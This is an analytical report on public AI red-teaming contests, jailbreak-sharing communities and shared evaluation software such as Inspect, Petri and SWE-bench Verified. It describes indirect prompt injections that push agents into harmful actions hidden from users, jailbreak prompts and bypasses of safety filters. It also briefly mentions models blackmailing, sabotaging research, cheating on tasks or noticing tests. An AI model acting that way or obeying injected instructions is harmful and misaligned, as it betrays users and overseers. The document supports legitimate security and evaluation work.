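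The judges started with one kind of award but soon added a $50 bounty for interesting single examples alongside a $500 bounty for systematic flaws. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, and after the first day the judges stopped paying the small bounty for them. But one security engineer earned several of the small bounties, learned what the judges wanted and went on to win larger awards, for a total of $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early money. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

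Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, won the grand prize for a single report. He showed that OLMo would give legal advice and summarise laws that did not exist. His first version had eight examples, and the judges asked for 20. The Allen Institute then changed the model card to warn people not to rely on the model for professional advice.

This change was made within two days and documented, and no comparable change is documented from the 2023 event. But the model still gave legal advice afterwards, and a lawyer in a hurry may not read a model card. The Allen Institute had already ruled out using the model for legal advice in other documentation, which the participants had not seen, so Shea-Blymyer had found a gap in the card more than a danger the institute had overlooked. Other participants found jailbreaks that the developers had not accounted for and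 could use to improve later versions.

While reading the reports, the judges also discovered that WildGuard was running on a more permissive setting than they had expected. Some participants had exploited this setting rather than a weakness in either model. Mistakes like this also happen in commercial products, which combine several components, and a test of the model alone would miss them.

### A pilot open to any adult in the US

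Humane Intelligence took the open format online in September and October 2024, in a pilot for ARIA, an AI risk assessment programme run by the US standards agency NIST. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three tasks, in which participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

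Revealing a film's ending does little harm, so a test that uses spoilers is easier to open to everyone, without background checks. Kennedy and colleagues argue that an open crowd can bring in the norms and ways of speaking of the people who will use a system. They report neither the number of successful attacks nor any fixes that followed.

The pilot was also a qualifying round. Humane Intelligence chose a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person at a security conference that October. Four owners of models or applications had applied to have their products tested. In another exercise that year, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator tested models in nine countries and languages. The regulator could use the results to build new tests, a more definite outcome than most public events have had.

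### Running an arena without managers

Gray Swan, a security start-up founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, held its first prize contest in September and October 2024. The company reported 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. By December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes.

The contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated situations. In one, an attacker tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was the main sponsor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to the $171,800 in prizes.

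Nobody assigned people to models or told them what to try. Gray Swan ranked contestants by their number of different breaks, and paid separate prizes for being the first to break a particular model in a particular situation. This gave people a reason to move on after a success and try something nobody had managed. Gray Swan also offered prizes for first-time contestants. According to Gray Swan (2025), the top five contestants each had 924 breaks and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 21 × 44, they had probably broken 21 of the 22 models in all 44 situations.

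Contestants saw invented names instead of the models' real ones, which made it harder to target a disliked company or avoid a model with a good reputation. In a later contest, Gray Swan gave each participant a different set of names and listed them alphabetically, so the model at the top, which was selected by default, was effectively random for each person. Most models in that contest had between 130 and 160 attackers.

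AI judges scored each attempt almost immediately, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to experts at AISI. In the later contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model usually also scored the agent's final message. Gray Swan used hashes to find identical attacks on the same model in the same situation and counted them as one, but close imitations still counted separately.

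Gray Swan collected attacks cheaply, paying $171,800 for about 62,000 successful ones, or $2.76 each, while the 2024 DEF CON event paid an average of $37 per report. Neither figure includes staff or computing costs. Of the 161 people who won money from Gray Swan, the ten at the top of the leaderboard took 31% of the total.

Benkler thought such projects must keep the effort of checking low, and Gray Swan did so by deciding in advance what would count as a failure. That makes 1.8 million attempts manageable, but contestants earn nothing for a problem that is not on the list. Shea-Blymyer's report about legal advice would have scored zero in an arena that did not include legal advice.

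### Two success rates

In the later contest, attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read during a task, such as an email or a web page. They had to make the agent take a harmful action and not reveal it to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The table compares these results with totals from Gray Swan's model-by-model figures for the 2025 agent contest.

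| | 2025 agent contest | Hidden-instruction contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest rate for any model | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Highest rate for any model | 6.5% | 8.5% |

The two contests used different models and situations, and the second required attackers to hide what they had done, so the results don't show that agents had become slightly safer. In the first contest, people could attack an agent directly in conversation or through material it read, and attacks through that material worked much more often.

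Attempts are also reported differently. The count of 271,588 excludes exact duplicates, but the published figures for the first contest don't mention removing any. Removing duplicates can change the success rate. If 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed, but 20 of those successes are copies of the other 20, the success rate is 4% with the copies and about 2% (20/980) without them.

In the later contest, people could also try an attack and see the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. An attempt that worked but that nobody submitted does not count as a success. Of the 67,634 submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a figure of 12.7% for the earlier contest, but it divides successes by user sessions rather than by attempts.

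These percentages don't measure a skilled attacker's chance of success. A contestant who fails 99 times and then finds an attack that always works has a success rate of 1%. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use. Contestants had more information than most real attackers would, since they could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But they had only one chance to influence the agent in each attempt, while a real attacker might continue over several turns.

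Comparisons between models in the same contest are more reliable, because contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. In the hidden-instruction contest, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both contests, a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it resisted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and the developer and its training methods seemed to matter more.

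### A benchmark that has to stay secret

Successful attacks can be reused to test other models. Gray Swan selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest to make the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. It chose up to five good attacks for each pairing of a model and a situation, and used a stricter AI judge to filter out doubtful ones. It then tried the attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest.

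With one attack per situation, models broke the rules in 20 to 60% of situations. With ten attacks per situation, most models broke them in nearly all situations. The 3.5% success rate from the same contest is lower because it counts every failed attempt, while these figures show how often someone could succeed using attacks that had already worked.

Gray Swan therefore decided to keep the benchmark private, both to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training their models to resist only those attacks. Even a private benchmark becomes outdated, however. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, helped analyse the hidden-instruction contest, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their results every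 three months with new contests.

The companies that sponsored the 2025 contest received all its attacks. The next time, Gray Swan gave each participating lab only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, while AISI and CAISI got everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, a Chinese model. Those attacks had failed against every closed model.

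This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but it leaves a gap in what other labs learn. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44 and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the contest. Under these rules, Anthropic receives those attacks, but rival labs don't unless a government institute passes them on. Other labs can ask Gray Swan to run the benchmark on their models, which would reveal a problem but not necessarily how to fix it. Longpre and colleagues found the same gap in ordinary flaw reporting.

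The attacks also have no set publication date. Seven of the 22 models in the 2025 results kept their invented names because the labs asked Gray Swan not to identify them. Project Zero, by contrast, names the vendor early and sets the publication date itself.

### Groups that share jailbreaks

People were sharing jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and other sites before Gray Swan offered them money. For their paper *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from the year beginning in December 2022. A small core of users seems to have done most of the work of improving them, with 28 accounts refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Over the year, sharing moved from discussion forums towards websites that collect prompts, where people can copy one without joining a conversation.

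These groups had no embargo. Someone posted a prompt, and others reported whether it still worked. Developers could read the discussion for free, like anyone else, but they did not always act on it quickly. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on two OpenAI models, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. Most did it out of curiosity or for fun, and some were also worried about the harm AI might do. The interviewees described a team effort to test a model's limits without meaning to hurt anyone. People with criminal aims are much less likely to agree to an interview, so the interviews are better evidence about the hobbyists than about everyone who uses what they post.

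One Arena contestant, Kameron Bettridge, fits that description. *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* reports that he is a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who at first attacked models for fun. He had never fully supported AI and found it funny when a model failed. He later entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year.

Prizes may make people less willing to share, because anyone who posts a working attack helps their rivals. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three situations and found five. In each of the four groups that worked in the most situations, a single contestant had submitted every attack. These contestants may have kept their methods private, or nobody else may have wanted to copy them. If they kept them private, AISI and the labs received information that an open forum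 might have spread to everyone.

### Private bounties for biological misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic run private programmes to find jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise these programmes for their non-disclosure agreements. For its 2025 bounty on ChatGPT agent, for example, OpenAI invited people it already trusted and vetted new applicants. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical risks with a single jailbreak.

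Vetting reduces the risk of testers misusing the answers. It can also bring in people with the specialist knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, which most hobbyists lack, but it makes the crowd much smaller. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a similar division at Gray Swan. The public Arena uses only models with their safeguards on, while private contests sometimes use models without them and admit only vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

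Anthropic has tried both approaches on similar defences. It first invited outsiders to attack a version of Claude protected by constitutional classifiers, which are filters that look for questions and answers about weapons. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, but nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten.

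In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a revised system for a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Anthropic had revised the system because the first version refused too many harmless requests, and the new version may have been easier to break. The four successes therefore may not show that opening the test to the public helped.

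An organiser can also publish how often attacks work without publishing the attacks. Gray Swan's tracker shows the chance that an attempt to obtain help with biological weapons will get past a model's safeguards. In November 2026 this was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Outsiders can use these figures to compare companies on a dangerous subject, which they cannot do when all of a bounty's results are secret.

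### Do crowds find what staff miss?

Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a crowd that finds vulnerabilities a company's own team can't. None of these events tested this claim directly, because none gave a company's staff the same models, time and scoring rules as the public. Contestants broke every model in both Gray Swan contests, including many from labs that test their own models, but the labs' staff may have known about similar attacks and lacked a way to stop them.

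The contest results suggest that open entry is valuable mainly because it finds a few talented people, and less because a thousand ordinary contestants each contribute a little. In the hidden-instruction contest, one person wrote a family of 63 closely related attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a security company would have been unlikely to hire for the job.

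Other contests show a similar pattern. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day competition with 11 tasks. Of the 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved them all. Gray Swan's tracker lists 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 have broken a model.

Suppose that one person in 200 could find a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen people would find it is

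1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%,

while for a crowd of 464 it is about 90%. But companies don't choose their staff at random. If each of ten specialists had a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw, their combined chance would be about 89%, almost the same as the crowd's. The case for a crowd is therefore strongest when nobody knows in advance who will be good at the task. After a few contests, Gray Swan does know. It offered fast-tracked job interviews, at the company or at AISI, to the ten best contestants of 2025, and it invites top performers to work on private tests.

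The advantage of an open crowd may also be shrinking. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people now have both the ability and the interest. The Arena's Discord channel still had about 15,000 members, but he thought the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them involved. In October 2026 the company relaunched the Arena with easier challenges for beginners, training certificates and a $300,000 contest. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly good at red teaming without years of experience.

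Even talented red teamers mostly look for the flaws that are rewarded. The OLMo model card covered all the common uses of a language model, but most participants in 2024 tried to get past the model's safety filter. The judges also required reports in English because they had trouble grading other languages. This was understandable with 200 reports and two days, but it excluded flaws that appear only in other languages. Singapore's exercise was better designed to find these.

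Sponsors have an even stronger influence because they help decide what goes on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the hidden-instruction contest, which tested their own models. Gray Swan also depends on these companies commercially. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and reports that Gray Swan has raised $40 million. Sponsors still get embarrassing results. In the benchmark built from the later contest, 51% of the attacks succeeded against one of Amazon's models. AISI's role in appeals is a check on the judging, but not on the choice of situations.

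The case for public red teaming is weakest on what happens afterwards. Labs that receive thousands of successful attacks can use them for training and testing, but they don't have to fix anything or report whether they did. Dziemian and colleagues came closest to measuring improvement when they tried the same attacks on two generations of Google's models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest.

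This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the benchmark includes attacks that Gray Swan chose because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none that it chose because they had beaten Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the improvement may well be real, since Fredrikson also says that labs have made their models much harder to break since 2024. But labs have their own red teams and many other reasons to work on security, and no published result separates the effect of the contests from these other influences.

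## Shared evaluation software: LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect

A contest measures only the models entered in it, but labs release new models every few weeks. Someone then has to run the same tests in the same way, or the old and new scores won't be comparable. Researchers do this with software called an evaluation harness. Several widely used harnesses are free, and nobody is required to use them.

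### From a question to a score

MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, includes a question about how glucose gets into muscle cells. The right answer is A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4. To put this question to a model, a harness reads a task file, which specifies where to find the questions, how to word the prompt and how to score the reply. It builds the prompt from the question and its four options, usually preceded by five solved examples that show the expected format. It then sends the prompt to the model, and a scorer compares the reply with the right answer. After the last question, the harness averages the scores and saves a log. A good log contains every prompt, reply and setting, so that anyone who doubts the average can see how it was produced.

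Scoring a model's answers is hard because people can express the same idea in many ways, and the best tools for recognising equivalent answers are the language models that researchers are trying to test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem of evaluation. For example, a model that replies "through GLUT4" is right but has not written the letter A. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the problem by limiting the possible answers.

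Tests of agents need more software. The harness gives the model tools, then runs its commands in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment where mistakes do no harm) and returns the results, repeating this loop until the model finishes or runs out of time. Engineers call the software that manages the loop a scaffold.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company investigated by running three public implementations of MMLU on the same models. The first was the original code from the test's creators at Berkeley. The second came from HELM, a collection of tests maintained at Stanford. The third,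 which the leaderboard used, came from the LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI.

| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's version, for example, left out the line that named the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring differed more. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and counted the most probable letter as the model's answer, even if another token was more probable. HELM had the model write its answer and gave a point only if it wrote the right letter.

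EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. If every token has a probability of one half, a three-token answer gets 1/8 and a ten-token answer gets about 1/1,000. A harness can correct for length, and this choice can also change the score.

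Falcon 40B ranked first of these four models under EleutherAI's scoring but third under the original code. Hugging Face pointed out that anyone who perfectly reproduced LLaMA 65B would have compared their 48.8% with the published figure and concluded that the training had failed. Volunteers soon changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

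This was a coordination game, and matching the original code solved it but did not make MMLU a fairer test. GPT-NeoX 20B did little better than guessing (25%) when it had to choose a letter, but it reached 33% when the harness compared full answers. Biderman and colleagues found a larger gap on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the same model scored 72.4% in one format and 26.5% in another. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Mistral 7B did much better in the format where GPT-NeoX did worse. No single format suits every model, so any standard format will favor some of them.

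### How EleutherAI's harness spread

EleutherAI could not make anyone use its software. But a small team could save months by using it instead of writing its own code for dozens of tests, and the leaderboard gave model makers a reason to care about their scores. Around 300,000 people a month were using the leaderboard by 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Researchers began to describe their methods by naming a task and a version of the harness. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the harness, call this a de facto reporting standard.

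The maintainers let users choose which tests to run but set a default procedure for each one. If the people who train language models broadly agree on a procedure, the maintainers use that. Otherwise they follow the test's official code if it is clear. If it isn't, they follow any broad agreement among people who evaluate models, and if there is none, they choose the common version they prefer.

They put the model makers first because makers are harder to persuade than evaluators, many users will copy the makers anyway, and some makers don't let outsiders run their models, so others can get a comparable score only by copying their method. This is a practical way to get agreement without authority, but it gives the companies under test a good deal of influence over how others test them.

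Many of the maintainers' lessons concern details that papers leave out. MMLU scores change by several percentage points depending on whether each question or each subject counts equally. One ARC question has five options when almost all the others have four. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish their exact code and prompts, since a written description is rarely enough. They also made the harness report a margin of error by default, because few people would calculate one themselves.

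The leaderboard's success also gave people a reason to game it. Some trained their models to suit details of the harness's format, such as the characters that separate parts of a prompt, which raised their scores without making the models more capable.

Companies can also ignore the shared tools. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes model makers for reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, and gives its own results with every prompt and answer. Outsiders can't always check a company's figures this way, because many companies hide the token probabilities that some tests need, and running a large set of tests through a paid interface is expensive. To work out how Mistral and Meta had run ARC, Biderman and colleagues had to try different prompts until one gave scores similar to the published ones.

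### A government's tool that others adopted

AISI, the British government body that sponsored Gray Swan's 2025 contest, released its own harness, Inspect, in May 2024. AISI designed it for agents as well as question-and-answer tests. A researcher builds an Inspect test from datasets, agents, tools and scorers, and can replace one part without rewriting the others. The same test can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, or on an open model on the researcher's own computer. A log viewer shows what an agent did at each step.

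UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that by 2026 more than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect, and that it came with over 200 ready-made evaluations. These figures measure interest in the software but not how much testing people do with it. Two specialist organisations replaced their own harnesses with Inspect, which is better evidence of its value.

One of them was Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* called Inspect the obvious "Schelling point for the community", or focal point. Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests whenever a partner used different software. It worried about losing control over design decisions, and it still disagreed with Inspect's decision not to prioritise type safety (automatic checks that each part of a program receives the right kind of data). But during a three-month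 trial, Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many features by the next morning. Apollo concluded that the developers would probably maintain the software for at least a few years.

The other was METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. It had built a harness called Vivaria in 2023 but now advises people starting new projects to consider Inspect instead (*Vivaria*). Before it switched, METR ran the same tasks in both. The table gives each model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

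| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares models' scores task by task and finds a significant difference between Vivaria and Inspect only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit these two models slightly better. The larger gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. When METR ran three models on a new, larger set of tasks, the two harnesses gave almost identical results.

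Changing the tasks had a bigger effect. METR dropped 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could cheat. It also added 73 tasks. The time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. METR attributes most such changes to the new tasks and to chance. METR removed or changed almost a third of the tasks it had designed and used itself, so less carefully checked collections probably contain many errors too.

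### Who is in charge of Inspect?

AISI cannot order METR or Apollo to use Inspect, and anyone who dislikes AISI's decisions can copy the code and change it, so in that sense nobody is in charge of Inspect's users. But the software has had a paid team and a clear leader, JJ Allaire, who created it at AISI and later founded the non-profit Meridian Labs. AISI and Meridian Labs now develop Inspect together.

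This resembles Benkler's contributor who needs the tool anyway. AISI would have had to build something like Inspect for its own tests of frontier models, so sharing it took relatively little extra work. Users also know who makes the decisions, unlike members of the groups Freeman described. But AISI's needs will probably come first. Apollo expected to benefit partly because its needs overlapped with AISI's, so a group that tests for different problems may benefit less.

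Depending on one government for funding is also risky, as the CVE programme's funding scare in 2025 showed. If AISI stopped paying for Inspect, the software would survive because the code is public and Meridian Labs knows it well, but someone else would have to pay the programmers.

### The struggle to maintain Inspect Evals

Inspect's core software has been easier to sustain than the tests that run on it. AISI, the Vector Institute in Canada and the British non-profit Arcadia Impact created a separate collection called Inspect Evals so that researchers would not each have to write their own version of the same tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how Arcadia recruited volunteers in cohorts. Volunteers wrote the code for published tests, and Arcadia's engineers reviewed it and asked for changes. AISI paid the engineers as contractors, and according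 to Jay Bailey, their technical lead, they were not the team that ran Inspect.

By September 2025, the collection had more than 90 evaluations. Its users included AISI, CAISI (AISI's American counterpart), METR and RAND. That autumn, Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. Because of budget limits and a new tax requirement, it received enough for 1.2. Arcadia calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most contributions and bug reports within its own deadlines, and it expected to have less than 45.

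Arcadia had also surveyed its users, including eight staff at AISI and CAISI. Users reported that some evaluations crashed, while others appeared to work but had badly configured tools or gave credit to models that had cheated. An update to a Hugging Face software package had stopped some evaluations from running. Users who didn't trust the code checked it themselves, so several teams were repeating the same work.

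Arcadia raised $50,000 on Manifund, a website for small grants, from people who give away money on others' behalf. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions. A programmer also sought funding there for three months of full-time work on Inspect, partly to build a career in the field. Motives like these can lead people to write a new test, but they are a weak reason to keep fixing bugs for years.

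The maintainers eventually gave up trying to review everything. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories and submitted only a short file that points to the code. By then, the collection had more than 120 evaluations. Thorough checks took too long to require of everyone, and a change that one evaluation needed could break another. The results of most quality checks now inform users but don't stop a submission.

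Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can still block a listing if the submitted evaluation doesn't run, doesn't match its description or has security problems. A maintainer can overrule it, and a contributor can appeal. Anthropic's software is screening tests that people will run on Anthropic's models, which is slightly awkward, but the checks are narrow. A more important limitation is that they don't establish whether the test's answers are correct.

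The original collection, now maintained by the London non-profit Generality Labs, has also become less open. As of UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, the maintainers accept code changes only from people they have approved in advance. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. Asking for logs is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but someone without approval who finds a wrong answer can no longer send in the fix.

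### A common format for results

Many researchers will never agree on one harness, but they could still record their results in the same way. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format and a public database. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, their settings and how they calculated the score. It can also include every question and answer. Converters translate logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness into this format. FLARE-AI takes a similar approach to flaw reports.

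By May 2026 the database contained over 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 different formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning these tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The database keeps both of LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores and records how each was produced.

Almost all of the records (98%) omit which company's service or which software ran the model, although this can change the model's answers. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. That probably helped the database grow, but it also means two scores in the same format may still not be comparable.

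Complete logs let researchers find out why scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared the answers one by one with HELM's official records. For one test, the same instructions selected different questions because other software had changed the order of rows in a data file. In another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers that scored a little higher. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and the rest probably differed because of randomness. The researchers could not have found any of these causes from the average scores alone.

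Developers are also connecting rival tools directly. Harbor, another system for running agent tests, has its own format, but an extra package now lets Inspect users run Harbor's tests without switching tools.

### Petri, from a lab to a non-profit

Labs have released test software too. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, which uses language models to look for bad behaviour in other models. A researcher describes a situation, such as one in which a model might resort to blackmail. An auditor model plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

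Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI used a pre-release version in its tests of that model. AISI later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026 because of this kind of concern: a competitor might hesitate to rely on tests that Anthropic controls. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is now part of the same family of tools as Inspect.

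The transfer means that Anthropic no longer decides how Petri develops, but Petri's scores still depend on the situations researchers choose and on which models act as auditor and judge, so two labs with different judges may get different results. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with a product's real instructions and scaffold, so that the tested model is less likely to detect that it is in a test. This improvement will be most useful to the labs themselves, because outsiders often can't see a commercial product's instructions or scaffold.

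### How much of an agent's score is noise?

Using a shared harness doesn't remove the random variation in agent scores. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by agents to fix real software bugs, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove most of the randomness.

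Take two equally good agents whose scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation of the gap between them is

1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, one agent will appear to lead by two points or more about 35% of the time. Running each agent five times and averaging the results cuts this to about 3.5% but costs five times as much, and many papers report only one run.

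Averaging doesn't help if the two agents ran under different conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that computing resources alone changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by six percentage points. The top models on such tests are often only a few points apart. An agent may fail just because its sandbox runs out of memory or time. The team behind Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which had fewer timeouts and errors. Nobody had to order this change, because the published method was easy to copy.

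The choice of scaffold also affects scores. Batzner and colleagues collected results from a test of reproducing scientific papers, in which switching from one scaffold to Claude Code greatly improved the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and reduced that of another. A score therefore describes a model and scaffold together, and outsiders can't fully reproduce results that a lab obtained with a private scaffold.

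### Why keep more than one harness?

Apollo's reasons for hesitating over Inspect are also reasons to keep alternatives. A team that owns its harness can add features without waiting for anyone and leave out whatever it doesn't need. A specialised tool may also be simpler and easier to debug than a general-purpose one.

Comparing harnesses also exposes errors. Hugging Face could explain LLaMA's low score because three implementations of MMLU existed, and METR could measure the effect of its scaffold because it still had Vivaria. If everyone had used the same code, they would have got the same number, and a mistake in the code could have gone unnoticed for a long time. This is a particular concern when governments share code. According to Michael Schmatz of AISI, CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the copy in Inspect Evals. Matching Cybench results from the two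 institutes are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem.

There are barely enough people to maintain the existing tools, and every extra harness takes some of their time, so writing every test twice would be wasteful. But for the few tests that could affect whether a dangerous model is released, a second team could write its own version from the published description and compare the logs with those from Inspect. That might take an engineer a few weeks, which is worth it to avoid two governments relying on results affected by the same bug.

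## Shared benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Chatbot Arena and safety tests

Two labs that use the same harness still can't compare results if they run different tests, and nobody assigns the tests. A score means little until other labs have published theirs, so each lab tends to report the benchmarks its rivals reported last time, and a few become focal points.

A popular benchmark gives people who never meet the same goal to work toward. A set of 500 programming problems with a scoring rule turns the vague aim of getting "better at programming" into a specific one. A student can find out within days whether a new idea beats the best published result, and a company can see which rival is ahead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks also influence funding, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people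 make it their target. Companies can raise a score without improving a model, for example by training on the answers or by testing many versions and publishing the best result.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses bugs that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It can't see the tests used to grade that fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that everything else still works.

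OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety framework to judge how well a model could act without human help, but some of the benchmark's problems were unfair. In one, the bug report was about a program that ignored a setting. But the hidden test required the program to display a warning in the exact words the project's developers had chosen, in a discussion the model wasn't given.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with 93 Python developers to remove such problems. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and a single serious objection was enough to reject one. They rejected 68.3%, leaving about 540, of which OpenAI kept 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty,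 so the original benchmark had understated the model's ability.

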